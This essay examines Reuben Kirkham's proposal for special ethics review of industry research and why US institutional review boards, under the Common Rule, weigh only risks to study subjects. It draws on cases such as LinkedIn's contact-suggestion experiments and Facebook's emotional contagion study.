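# Special ethical review of industry research for its effects on society

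## What research ethics review is, and the proposal for a second kind

In research ethics review, a committee examines a planned study on people and can stop it. The committee is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee in many other countries. An IRB considers how a study could affect its participants. The computer scientist Reuben Kirkham proposed a second kind of review for research with ties to companies in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022). Reviewers would assess how much influence the company has over the research and whether the research could harm people outside the study.

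The existing kind of review applies unevenly to universities and companies. A master's student who wants to send an anonymous online questionnaire to a few dozen people for a thesis must first apply for review. Under the University of Rhode Island's guide for researchers, *Does My Project Need IRB Review?*, even an anonymous online survey counts as interaction with human subjects, and the IRB must approve the project or declare it exempt before work begins. A student who skips this step can lose credit or have the thesis refused. Federal rules exempt many harmless surveys from full review, but the researcher may still need approval from a university office, as the University of Nevada, Reno requires in *Exempt Review and Approval* (2026).

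LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, did not need such permission to vary the contacts it suggested to more than 20 million members. Natasha Singer of The New York Times described the tests in a 2022 article that the NZ Herald reprinted. The first wave, in 2015, included over 4 million people, and the second, in 2019, included more than 16 million. Some versions of the algorithm led members to form more links with distant acquaintances, and others led them to form fewer. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022), the resulting paper in the journal Science, found that such weak ties help people change jobs. Members who had seen more suggestions of moderately distant contacts were twice as likely to get a job at those contacts' companies as members who had seen more suggestions of close contacts.

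None of the LinkedIn members knew about the experiment, as the bioethicist Craig Klugman pointed out in The Hastings Center's *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent*, and the law does not require a private company like LinkedIn to have its research reviewed. The Science paper had an author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and MIT's IRB did approve the study. But LinkedIn had designed the tests to improve its product, and the researchers thought of using them to test a sociological theory only after the first wave, when some 4 million people had been through the experiment.

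### What an IRB does

The Common Rule, a federal regulation (45 CFR 46, subpart A), determines which research American IRBs review and by what criteria. In *Federal Protection for Human Research Subjects*, a report for Congress, Williams (2005) traces the rule to a 1974 regulation that followed several cases of harm to research subjects, including the US Public Health Service's syphilis study at Tuskegee, Alabama. It is called the Common Rule because sixteen federal agencies adopted the core of that regulation in 1991.

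The rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates. Its current text, *Protection of Human Subjects* in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. Someone whom a study affects in another way, such as an applicant with no LinkedIn account who loses a job to a member with better contacts, is not a subject, however large the effect.

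An IRB has at least five members. One must work mainly in science, one must work mainly outside it, and one must have no affiliation with the institution, personally or through close family. A university's board can therefore lawfully have only one member from outside the university. Members may not help review a project in which they have a conflicting interest.

Researchers send the board their proposal and planned consent form, and later send progress reports and reports of any injuries. The members check that risks to subjects are as low as a sound design allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge. They also look at consent, privacy and the fair choice of subjects. One clause excludes from their review the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy. The board decides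 by majority vote whether to approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. It can also halt a study that breaks the board's conditions or does unexpected serious harm to subjects. University officials cannot approve a study that the board has not approved.

A review board may ask for small changes to a study. The former chair of an IRB at a management consulting firm describes one in *Research Ethics From the Inside*, in Issues in Science and Technology. The firm planned to phone people about violence by their partners, and the board worried that a partner might overhear. The researchers added a question after the consent step, asking whether it was a safe time to talk or whether the interviewer should call back.

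### Four forms of industry research

Industry research is research that a company carries out, pays for, takes part in, or makes possible with its data, models, computing power or staff. The company's control over the work varies widely across these arrangements, so it helps to distinguish four forms.

In-house research is done by a company's own employees, usually on its own systems, and the company decides whether to share it with anyone outside. LinkedIn's tests began as in-house research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on the effects of the algorithm of X, formerly Twitter, which ran on millions of users and did not require IRB approval, consent or payment.

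In a joint project, company staff and outside academics work on the same study. Platforms routinely run experiments but rarely let academics use that capacity, according to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), which lists partnerships with Meta, Twitter and Reddit among the exceptions. In a recent example, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. The company built the filters being tested and supplied the data with identities removed. Yale University's IRB approved both trials. Nextdoor read the manuscript before submission, but only to check the description of its platform and to keep confidential information out.

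Ethics review may cover only part of a joint project. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes work by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on emotional reliance on a chatbot. The two institutions obtained IRB approval and participants' explicit consent for a 28-day trial, which 981 people completed. OpenAI also ran software over more than 3 million real conversations, with no human reading them, and collected 4,076 survey responses from users. The main text reports no IRB approval for the conversation analysis or the survey. The researchers held that users should know about, and opt in to, any experiment on their emotional well-being, and gave this as one reason for running the separate trial.

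Funded academic work is done at a university with company money, and the company may have no part in the study itself. A company's support can also help researchers indirectly, because public funders often favour applicants who have an industry partner. Kirkham notes that Microsoft Research was a listed partner on more than £340 million of grants from the EPSRC, the British public funder for engineering and physical sciences.

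Other academics take no money from a company but still depend on it. Someone who studies posts through a platform's data interface, tests a commercial AI model or uses donated computing power can do only what the company's terms permit, and the company can change the terms.

### Kirkham's argument

Most of Kirkham's paper concerns academic freedom, the freedom of scholars to question received wisdom and publish what they find. It makes seven proposals for protecting that freedom from companies. The sixth, special ethical review, takes up two paragraphs and a list.

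Companies have run troubling experiments on people. Kirkham's example is the Facebook "contagion" study, in which the company altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether emotions spread. Such experiments carry risks for their subjects, and one remedy would be review by an independent IRB, which mostly does not happen. Even if it did, Kirkham argues, risks would remain for people beyond the direct subjects, and he considers these social impacts the main concern. He therefore concludes that a special process is "arguably required" to deal with them. He thinks a body independent of both university and industry should run it, and suggests an administrative tribunal, because existing boards are often not independent of the university and could come under pressure from it.

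*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), a paper on ethics statements in AI research, describes institutional review boards (IRBs) as concerned with direct effects on human subjects and less with what later comes of the research. Boards do sometimes look further. A consulting firm's IRB once reviewed a court-mandated study of a community whose water a manufacturer had polluted with a carcinogen. The manufacturer's lawyers had written specifications that would understate the damage to health. Taking part was unlikely to hurt anyone, but the board saw that unsound results could deprive the participants, and everyone else in their position, of proper compensation. It worked to strengthen the design, but the client was free to go elsewhere and cancelled the contract. The board's former chair, writing in *Issues in Science and Technology*, suspects that another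 contractor then ran the study as first written.

Kirkham's conclusion is weaker than his premise. Even if IRBs do not address social risks, a new review may not be the best remedy, because competition authorities, consumer law, journals and funders can each deal with some of them. Kirkham does not weigh these alternatives in this passage, though elsewhere in the paper he favours one of them, arguing that conferences and journals should refuse work based on company resources to which other academics had no fair access.

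### The five questions

The review would consider matters such as these:

1. Independence: does the relationship with the company put the independence of the research at risk?
2. Fair access: did the researchers obtain the data and other company resources through a fair process?
3. Skewed resources: is there a slant in what the company provided that would let it shape the findings, or keep uncomfortable questions out of the study?
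4. Corporate advantage: could the company gain an advantage with wider ethical risks, for instance by preventing fair competition, undermining consumers' interests or deflecting regulators?
5. Academic freedom: does the arrangement threaten academic freedom, directly or indirectly?

For the LinkedIn study, these questions bring up facts that an IRB would not usually consider. LinkedIn's policy bars outside researchers from experimenting on its members, so no independent team could have repeated the test. Sinan Aral, the MIT author, had received a research fellowship grant from Microsoft, but that was in 2010, so the connection is weak. Catherine Flick, who studies computing and social responsibility at De Montfort University, thought the study was closer to marketing, because its lesson is that people who want jobs should spend more time on LinkedIn. Aral defended the experiments as a way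 to find a better algorithm and then give it to everyone. According to the NZ Herald article, LinkedIn had used the findings in several features but had not changed the contact suggestions themselves.

The list fits awkwardly with the argument for it. Kirkham's case rests on harm to society, but only the question about corporate advantage directly concerns such harm. The rest concern the conduct of research: who controls it, who gets in, and what they are free to find. The paper partly connects the two with an earlier premise, that computer science now informs decisions about whole populations and the public cannot always rely on a field whose members are not free. On this view, a slanted finding harms everybody who acts on it. But a reviewer who wanted to know whether an experiment could move an election, or shift jobs from one group to another, would have to add their own questions.

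The list also suits some forms of industry research better than others, because Kirkham's wording assumes a relationship between a company and a university. In-house research involves no such relationship, and the answer to the question about independence is obvious.

| Form | Questions with most force | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In-house work | Skewed resources, corporate advantage | The company picks the topic and decides what to publish |
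| Joint projects | All five | The company can choose its partners, supply the data and influence the design |
| Funded academic work | Independence, academic freedom | The researcher may need the next grant |
| Dependent academic work | Fair access, skewed resources, academic freedom | The company decides who sees what, and can withdraw access |

The proposal comes from one short passage in a paper about computer science, which Kirkham posted in June 2022 as a contribution to starting a debate. Kirkham singles out computer science for reasons specific to the field: technology companies sponsor its main conferences, their employees help decide which papers get in, and many of its doctoral students take company internships. The LinkedIn study tested a theory from sociology, so the problem evidently extends beyond computer science, but Kirkham doesn't argue that the list of questions applies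 there too. In the passage, Kirkham also doesn't explain what would count as a bad answer to any of the questions, or try them out on a real study.

No university, journal, funder or government appears to have adopted the list since, nor does any later work appear to have developed it. The most similar proposal comes from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who want journals to require approval from an independent IRB before publishing any technology research on human subjects. They report that journals now routinely waive this requirement for companies, even for experiments meant to alter emotions or voting. They also want stricter disclosure of company ties, and want editors and reviewers to consider whether a company's data or design could have biased a result. These measures partly overlap with Kirkham's questions about independence and skewed resources, with journals in place of the tribunal.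 They would not create a review of effects on society, because an IRB applying the Common Rule to a company's experiment would still have to exclude the long-range effects of the findings from its decision.

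## Why institutional review boards judge risks to individual subjects

American review boards concentrate on research subjects because the scandals that led to the boards' creation involved doctors who harmed their own patients. Congress and federal officials wrote the rules to stop that from happening again. They considered effects on society at several points but mostly left them to someone other than the boards.

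### Scandals in medicine

After the Second World War, the US government greatly increased its funding for medical research. Schrag (2009), in *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, a history of the regulations based partly on government archives, reports that the grant programme of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) grew from $4 million in 1947 to more than $100 million in 1957. Some of the experiments used people who could not easily refuse. In the late 1950s, a researcher fed hepatitis viruses to children at a school for the mentally disabled. Their parents had consented, and he reasoned that the children would catch hepatitis there anyway. In 1963, a cancer researcher with NIH money injected cancer cells into 22 patients at a Brooklyn hospital without explaining the experiment or asking for their consent. He believed that the procedure was safe and that the word "cancer" would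 trouble them unnecessarily. The Harvard medical professor Henry Beecher described both cases and twenty others in an influential 1966 article.

A medical committee already had to approve risky studies at NIH's own research hospital. In February 1966 the surgeon general extended this kind of review to outside grants. Researchers could receive money from the Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, only if colleagues at their institution first reviewed how the work would protect "the rights and welfare of the individual or individuals involved". This was the first federal requirement for review boards outside the government, and it already defined their job as protecting the people in the study.

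The requirement became law after the Tuskegee scandal. In July 1972 the reporter Jean Heller revealed that the Public Health Service had observed the effects of syphilis in 399 African American men for forty years without offering them treatment. Senators held hearings the next year, mostly on abuses in medicine, but they also worried about experiments in changing people's behaviour, especially in prisons and mental hospitals, where researchers might pass an experiment off as treatment. Officials at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare feared that Congress would give oversight of such research to a separate agency, so they rushed out formal regulations in May 1974. Weeks later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions that applied for Public Health Service research grants to have a board "to protect the rights of the human subjects of such research".

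The Tuskegee study had also harmed people who were never its subjects. From 1975 the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as a result. These figures appear in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), recommendations to the federal health department from the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP).

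The 1974 Act also created a temporary National Commission to study research ethics. The commission wrote the Belmont Report, the statement of ethical principles behind the American rules. The Belmont Report recognises that research can bring risks and benefits to subjects, their families and society at large. SACHRP thinks the mention of families may be a reference to Tuskegee. When these risks and benefits are balanced, the report says, the effects on the immediate subject "will normally carry special weight". The regulations give much less weight than the report does to effects on everybody else.

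Schrag found that when officials brought social science under the same rules, they did think about it, "just not very hard", and borrowed a safeguard from medicine without looking into alternatives. The commission's survey covered 2,039 projects and recorded three breaches of confidentiality that had harmed or embarrassed a subject. Such a survey can detect injuries to participants, but it would miss a study that changed how officials treated a whole group of people, which is a more likely way for social research to do harm.

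### The approval test

Section 46.111 of the Common Rule lists the criteria that a study must meet. Under the second, 46.111(a)(2), a board weighs a study's risks against its value. The main phrases work as follows:

- "Risks to subjects": the board counts risks to people who meet the legal definition of a human subject. The criterion includes nobody else's.
- "are reasonable in relation to": the rule has no formula for this. The 1974 version, which the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* reprints beside its successors, was more demanding. Benefits had to outweigh the risks by enough to justify letting the subject accept them.
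- "anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects": a study can pass without doing its subjects any good.
- "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result": this phrase brings in the benefit to everyone else, such as future patients.
- "only those risks and benefits that may result from the research": a patient in a drug trial may already be having a risky treatment. The board leaves out the risks that the patient would have faced anyway.

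Under the long-range effects clause, a board "should not consider" what applying the findings may eventually affect, such as public policy.

The clause excludes these effects from the risks a board may consider, but not from the benefits. A board reviewing the LinkedIn experiments could have counted a better understanding of how people find work as a benefit, but it could not have counted as a risk the chance that employers would read the paper and start to prefer well-connected applicants.

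The 1974 wording suggests an explanation. The board had to decide whether to let a subject accept a risk, and the value of the knowledge mattered because it could justify asking the subject to accept it. The commission followed the same logic in 1978, when it advised boards not to block a study merely because it looked scientifically unimportant, if it posed no significant risk to subjects. If a board has to decide only whether it is fair to ask this of the subject, harm to third parties may seem irrelevant, since it does not increase the subject's own risk.

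That defence only partly succeeds. People who take a risk for the sake of knowledge have a stake in whether that knowledge will do more good than harm. A board that counts only the good will overestimate the value of the research they are taking the risk for.

### Where the clause came from

The commission that wrote the Belmont Report also wrote the clause, in a comment in its report on review boards, which the government printed in the Federal Register (1978). After advising boards to leave out long-range effects on society, the commission added that such effects might be relevant to the institution's own decision about whether to allow the research, and that the board could advise the officials who made that decision.

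Most of that arrangement disappeared in the drafting. The department's proposed rule of 1979 omitted the sentence about advising officials and the word "long-range". Without that word, the rule would have excluded every possible effect of applying the knowledge, however soon it came. The final rule of 1981 restored "long-range" and the public policy example, but not the sentence about advice. The Common Rule of 1991 kept the clause, and it is still there.

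The department, by then renamed Health and Human Services (HHS), received more than 500 comments on the commission's report and the proposed rule. In the preamble to its final rule, HHS (1981) noted that a few commenters found the clause unclear and wanted it deleted, while a few others agreed with it. HHS replied that it had clarified its intent, and repeated that boards should consider only what might result from conducting the research, not its possible long-range effects on public policy. HHS gave no reason for this limit in its reply, nor did the commission in its comment.

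HHS did preserve the other half of the commission's scheme in a different part of the rule. University officials can turn down a study that the board has approved, including because of its effects on society. This is a weak safeguard for research with industry ties, because the same officials may be hoping for the company's next grant.

### Possible reasons for the clause

In 2022, four decades after the rule, SACHRP justified it by describing long-range effects as speculative and often highly contingent on a chain of later events. This is a fair objection to many predictions. A board could never finish tracing every use of every finding, and researchers could not answer objections based on guesses about what a future government might do.

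The benefits of research are often as speculative as its long-range harms. Nobody knows before a trial whether its result will change medical practice, yet the board must judge the importance of the expected knowledge. The rule handles that uncertainty by limiting the board to knowledge that "may reasonably be expected to result". The drafters could have put the same limit on harms. When a government or a company commissions a study to make a particular decision, some of the effects on policy are also fairly easy to predict, and uncertainty is a poor reason to leave them out of the review.

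Another possible reason is that boards lack the expertise to judge effects on society. The 1981 preamble doesn't connect this argument to the clause, but a similar one came up when HHS proposed, in a neighbouring provision, that boards judge whether a study's methods suited its aims. Many commenters objected, and many of those argued that boards were there to protect subjects and could not judge scientific merit. HHS withdrew the requirement and left the matter to mechanisms such as peer review.

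A typical board would struggle to forecast a study's effects on the labour market or an election, but the rule lets it invite outside specialists to help with complex issues. When HHS took the review of scientific methods away from the boards, it could name another group that would check them, but it named nobody who would routinely check long-range effects. The boards' limited expertise is therefore a good argument for giving this work to a different body, as Kirkham proposes, rather than for leaving it undone.

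The remaining worry is that boards would block research whose conclusions they disliked. Social scientists raised it from the start. In 1966 members of the Society for the Study of Social Problems feared that local committees would be too sensitive to "political and personal considerations". In 1975 the board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) stopped a researcher from interviewing Boston activists who were breaking the law in their campaign against school busing. The researcher's colleague Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist, was outraged and became a leading critic of the boards.

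This is the best argument for the clause. Almost any study of crime, immigration or welfare could affect policy, and a board member who opposed the likely policy could present that opposition as concern about harm. But the MIT case shows that the clause gives only partial protection. The board's stated objection was that prosecutors might use the interviews against the activists. That is a risk to subjects, so the clause would have made no difference. It is also unclear from Schrag's account whether fear of political bias had anything to do with the clause, since the scientists were objecting to the boards' power in general. The argument is strongest against letting reviewers veto studies because of their effects on policy, and weaker against reviewers who can only advise or ask for changes in design.

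### Harm to people outside the study

Policy effects are only one kind of harm to outsiders. If a man tests a new contraceptive, his partner may become pregnant. Visitors to a student residence may use recycled wastewater that researchers are trying out on the residents. SACHRP calls such people non-subjects, meaning that they are exposed to a risk from research but do not meet the legal definition of a human subject.

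The Common Rule contains little about risks to people who are not research subjects. Boards must have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", and a separate part of the regulations protects fetuses and newborns. The approval criteria mention only subjects. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) nevertheless found nothing in the regulations that prohibits a board from considering non-subjects, and observed that many boards already did so. In March 2022 it recommended that all boards identify these risks and try to minimise them.

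It wanted to keep the task within bounds, partly because researchers already complain of "mission creep", the tendency of boards to take on one duty after another. It therefore proposed that boards look at four characteristics of a risk:

- Probability: how likely the harm is.
- Magnitude: how severe, intense or extensive it would be.
- Foreseeability: whether anyone could reasonably anticipate it. An unlikely harm may be foreseeable, and a harm that nobody could have predicted may turn out to be common.
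- Causal proximity: how directly the harm follows from the research itself, as opposed to later events or other people's decisions.

SACHRP also said that boards should review risks to non-subjects only when those risks are greater than minimal. The federal definition of minimal risk covers harm no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. If a specialist committee already handles a danger, such as radiation, the board can rely on that committee.

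Of the four characteristics, causal proximity matters most in deciding which social harms a board may consider. SACHRP's main example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of adolescents with criminal records, designed to test whether a chemical measurement could predict violence. The study or its results could stigmatise the family of any adolescent with a record. SACHRP treats this as a direct effect, which researchers might reduce by designing the study and presenting its findings carefully. The results could also persuade officials to put such families under surveillance or force them into programmes resembling boot camps. SACHRP places this harm outside review because someone in government would first have to learn of the findings, accept them and act on them. It makes similar distinctions in two other cases.

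| Study | Harm inside review | Harm outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression in brothers of young offenders | Stigma for families of adolescents with a record | New policies of surveillance or compulsory programmes |
| A subject's exposure to an infectious agent | A relative catches the infection and falls seriously ill | The relative has a rare toxic reaction to an off-label treatment |
| A cluster of adolescent suicides | Publication exposes and stigmatises families | Insurers refuse the families life insurance |

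This approach may exclude the worse harm because it is remote. Compulsory programmes would hurt the brothers more than stigma would, and they are plausible, since the obvious use for a test that predicts violence is to intervene early. SACHRP accepts this consequence. It notes that a harm can be highly probable and still causally remote, and that even serious and common effects fall outside the board's review if they are secondary.

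SACHRP also struggles to apply its distinction between direct and remote harms consistently. It treats the refusal of life insurance after the suicide study as remote. Yet its table of harms that boards should learn to recognise includes a study that finds a gene for early dementia, which could lead to discrimination against relatives who apply for life insurance. The table also includes a study of whether credit scores predict academic and professional performance, which SACHRP warns could worsen discrimination against poorer applicants for medical residencies. That harm would occur when hospitals used the finding to choose between applicants, which seems no more direct than an official using a finding to choose which families to watch.

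In a company experiment such as LinkedIn's, an outsider might miss out on a job because a member had better contacts. The loss could be serious, and the theory under test made it foreseeable that the suggestions would affect who found work. The long-range effects clause would not cover the loss, because it would happen during the experiment, without anyone applying the findings. But the harm looks remote because an employer's decision comes between the suggestion and the loss, and a slightly worse chance of getting a job is probably an everyday risk. The minimal-risk threshold compares the danger to a person with the dangers of ordinary life, so it is better suited to a study that puts one relative in hospital than to one that slightly disadvantages a very large number of strangers.

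Other research never reaches a board because it uses data that cannot identify anyone, so it legally has no human subjects. SACHRP acknowledged that publishing such research can still harm groups. It assigned responsibility for this harm to sponsors, institutions, researchers and journal editors, but did not propose a procedure for any of them.

### Whether the law prohibits wider review

Margaret Levi, a former director of a behavioural science centre at Stanford University who helped to propose a separate review there for effects on society, reads the rule more strictly. Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* quotes her as saying that boards are "legally prohibited from considering the ethical implications and downstream consequences of the research".

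The text supports a narrower claim, because it excludes only the long-range effects of applying knowledge. An infection that spreads from a subject to a relative comes from carrying out the study, so the clause does not stop a board from considering it. "Ethical implications" is broader still, since it includes consent and the fair choice of subjects, which boards must consider. The wording is also milder than an outright ban. Boards "shall" determine that a study meets the criteria, but they "should not" count long-range effects among its risks. The commission that devised the clause saw no conflict between it and a board that advised university officials about those effects.

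Levi is closer to being right about the effects that most concern her and Kirkham. A board that refused a study because the findings might lead to a harmful policy would be relying on the kind of risk that the rule tells it to leave out. SACHRP, which favoured a wider role for boards, also read the sentence as barring them from considering such risks and called it a "useful boundary".

Stigma from published results falls between these cases. SACHRP counts it as a direct effect of research, but HHS advised in 1981 that boards should consider only what results from the conduct of a study, and publication comes afterwards. The regulation's wording, "result from the research", is looser, so it allows SACHRP's reading but does not require it.

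The limit applies only to the board's decision under the Common Rule. A university can set up a second committee with different criteria, and its officials can act on that committee's advice. The law therefore does not prevent a special review, though it makes the existing boards poorly suited to conduct one.

### The line in other codes

Other countries describe the risks of research more broadly. SACHRP compared several codes in 2022, and this paragraph uses those editions, although some have since been revised. The 2018 edition of Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement recognised that research in fields such as genetics and sociology may involve the interests of "communities, societies or other defined groups". Australia's National Statement, also in a 2018 edition, required ethics committees to consider public safety before they approved transplants from animals to humans, because a new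 disease could spread from the patient to close contacts and beyond. The committee had to ask whether the research should proceed at all, given risks that nobody yet understood.

The international codes that SACHRP cited were more modest. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki required researchers to minimise possible harm to the environment. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences acknowledged in its guidelines that a study can disrupt a community's ordinary medical care and that publishing it can stigmatise groups. SACHRP quotes a critic who complained that the guidelines recommended only "sensitivity" to these risks.

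These passages show that a code for research on people can include the public among those at risk. They are weaker evidence about the effects that the American clause excludes. The Australian example concerns infection, which would come from the research itself. The general Canadian reference to societies does not show that boards there reject studies because of their likely influence on policy.

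American officials have also been willing to have research reviewed for its dangers to people other than its subjects. In 1974, the year of the National Research Act, NIH set up a committee to review the scientific, safety and ethical issues in research that recombines DNA. Institutions that do such research have biosafety committees, which assess the dangers to workers, public health, farming and the environment. Officials gave specialists the job of reviewing these biological hazards but created no equivalent review for social ones.

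### The rule and the committee in 2026

The Common Rule remains in the federal regulations. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the rule within HHS, last updated its page on the regulation, *45 CFR 46* (2016), in March 2026.

HHS terminated SACHRP effective 31 March 2025. *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (Bourque and Hesse, 2025) describes the committee as a group of expert volunteers, formed in 2003, who advised the agencies that regulate research on people. According to *Trump 2.0*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, HHS ended 75 of its 273 advisory committees that year. SACHRP's 2022 recommendations are still on the HHS website, but they were only advice. A board can follow them to protect non-subjects, or it can cite the approval criteria, which still mention only subjects, as a reason to consider no one else.

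## Why most company research gets no outside ethics review

The long-range effects clause limits what an IRB may count against a study, but most company research never goes before an IRB. No outsider checks even whether that research is safe for participants. Whether an IRB must review a study depends mainly on who funds it, who conducts it and what product it tests, and very little on how much harm it could do.

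### When the Common Rule applies to a company

The rule covers only research, which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. Companies often study their users for a narrower purpose. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, gives the example of Google, which once ran 41 experiments to find out which shade of blue made people more likely to click on advertisements. IRBs do not usually treat such tests as research, because companies run them to improve a product.

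Even for projects that count as research, the scope clause in the Social Security Administration's *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?* limits the Common Rule to those with a federal connection, and only where the department or agency involved has taken formal steps to bring such research under the rule. A company that took an NIH grant to study its users would need a review board's approval, but the Common Rule would not require approval if the company paid for the same study itself.

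Drugs and medical devices come under separate Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations, which also require IRB review. A company that pays for a trial of its own new drug may have to follow the FDA's regulations but not the Common Rule, according to OHRP's *Lesson 1*, a government training text. If NIH pays for the trial, both may apply. OHRP acknowledges that no comprehensive set of regulations protects subjects in studies without support from a Common Rule agency. A company therefore usually doesn't need a board's approval to study whether a news feed changes people's moods, though it would need approval to study whether a pill does.

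A company's project can come under an ethics board if a university is a partner. Universities that receive research money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) must file a Federalwide Assurance, a promise to comply with the rules. The promise must cover federally funded research, and HHS's *Assurance Process* explains that a university may extend it to all its research on people, whoever pays. Many universities apply the same standard as internal policy. But these commitments don't bind the company, and they apply only if the university's own researchers are "engaged" in research on human subjects.

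Some states go further than federal law. Since October 2002, Maryland has applied the federal regulations to all research on human subjects in the state, regardless of who funds it. *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, reproduced on FindLaw, expressly overrides any federal provision that would limit its coverage. The Maryland Attorney General can ask a court to stop unlawful research, and anyone can request the minutes of a review board's meetings.

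A company can also volunteer for outside review, as the genetic testing company 23andMe did when it decided to follow the Common Rule and use an outside IRB for all its research on people, whether or not it had federal money. Young (2020), in *New Tech Research Raises Ethical Challenges for IRBs and Investigators*, describes how the board and the company rewrote the consent form to explain more clearly what information 23andMe would share with others. They also discussed whether researchers should use data that people leave behind when they fill in an online survey, such as location, device type and clicking speed. 23andMe was a start-up at the time, so outside review is evidently within a small company's means. But it was asking customers to join a research programme, which is easier to submit to a board than a stream of tests that users never notice.

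### The emotional contagion study

No IRB reviewed the Facebook contagion study, Kirkham's example of a troubling company experiment, although two of the three researchers who designed it, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, were at Cornell University. The third, Adam Kramer, was at Facebook, which ran the experiment in January 2012. The three published the results in 2014 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

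For a week, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. One group saw fewer positive posts from their friends, and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number. Two control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. Users could still see the hidden posts on their friends' own pages, and no researcher read any of the text.

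The researchers then measured what share of the words in people's own posts was positive or negative. The differences from the control groups, in percentage points, were:

| Posts that Facebook hid | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

The largest change was one fewer positive word per thousand. Its standardised effect size was 0.02, a tenth of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. People also wrote 3.3% less when Facebook hid positive posts and 0.3% less when it hid negative ones.

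These averages suggest that the experiment had little effect on most users. They do not show how it affected already depressed users, who might have reacted more strongly. The study also measured words rather than feelings, so its evidence that moods spread is indirect.

The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a post on law professor James Grimmelmann's blog, shows that the paper and Cornell described the university's part differently. According to the paper, all three authors designed the research. Cornell said that Hancock and Guillory had contributed only to initial discussions, the analysis of results and the writing. Cornell's IRB concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in human research and that it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen results but no data. Cornell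 had promised to apply the Common Rule to all its research on people, regardless of funding, but the promise did not cover this study once the board had decided that it was not Cornell's research.

The journal's policy required IRB approval. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, told reporters that the authors had said Cornell approved the work because the data already existed. She had chaired an IRB for a decade and did not think the journal should second-guess one. Because Cornell left responsibility for the experiment with Facebook and the journal relied on Cornell, no board judged the risks.

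According to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer agreed with Cornell that federal policy did not require its board to review the study. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann (2015) warned of "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution avoids both review and informed consent by handing enough of a study to an unregulated one. He considered this the most urgent problem to fix. His worry remains even if Meyer is right, because other universities can divide the work the same way, and users face the same risk whether a professor or a company employee runs the software.

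The paper also stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined, but the version in force that January did not contain the word "research". In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, acknowledged in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. He defended the decision to publish and did not retract the paper, but he expressed concern that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. Like most of the controversy, his concerns were about the people in the experiment, not about how a company that could shift its users' moods might affect everyone else.

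Grimmelmann complained to Maryland's attorney general, Doug Gansler, that Facebook had broken the state's law. He made the same complaint about the dating site OkCupid, which had deliberately matched some users with incompatible people to see how they would react. He had asked both companies for the minutes of their review boards. Facebook refused and OkCupid did not answer, which he took as an admission that they had no boards. Facebook said that neither the Common Rule nor Maryland law applied, and Gansler said his office would look into the complaint, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*.

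Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objected that Grimmelmann's reading would put basic experiments in every industry at risk of breaking the law. The text of the statute supports Grimmelmann on funding, but it applies only to research. A test of button colours probably isn't research in the federal sense, while a published paper on how emotions spread is much harder to exclude. Awkwardly, a law that depends on this difference allows a company to reduce its legal risk by keeping its findings private.

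### Publication without a board's approval

More than a decade later, journals still publish company experiments that no IRB has approved. In October 2025, Bak-Coleman and colleagues called the practice routine and said they could not see why journals allow it. One of their examples is a paper by Facebook employees on how banning several prominent accounts affected hate speech. Some company studies do have approval; Yale approved Nextdoor's trials, for example. Bak-Coleman and colleagues support their claim with four papers rather than a count across journals, so it is uncertain how common the practice is.

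The waiver also makes findings harder to check. An academic who wanted to repeat an experiment like Facebook's would need permission from a board, which might refuse or insist on consent. So the company can publish a result that independent scientists cannot ethically try to reproduce. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see little reason to exempt companies just because their data come from everyday business. They add that records of approved studies would help show how many studies a company had started but never published.

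The PNAS case suggests that journals need to enforce their ethics policies. PNAS already required authors to name, in the paper itself, the committee that had approved their experiment. No committee had approved this one, and Fiske later regretted not insisting on the requirement.

### Review inside the company

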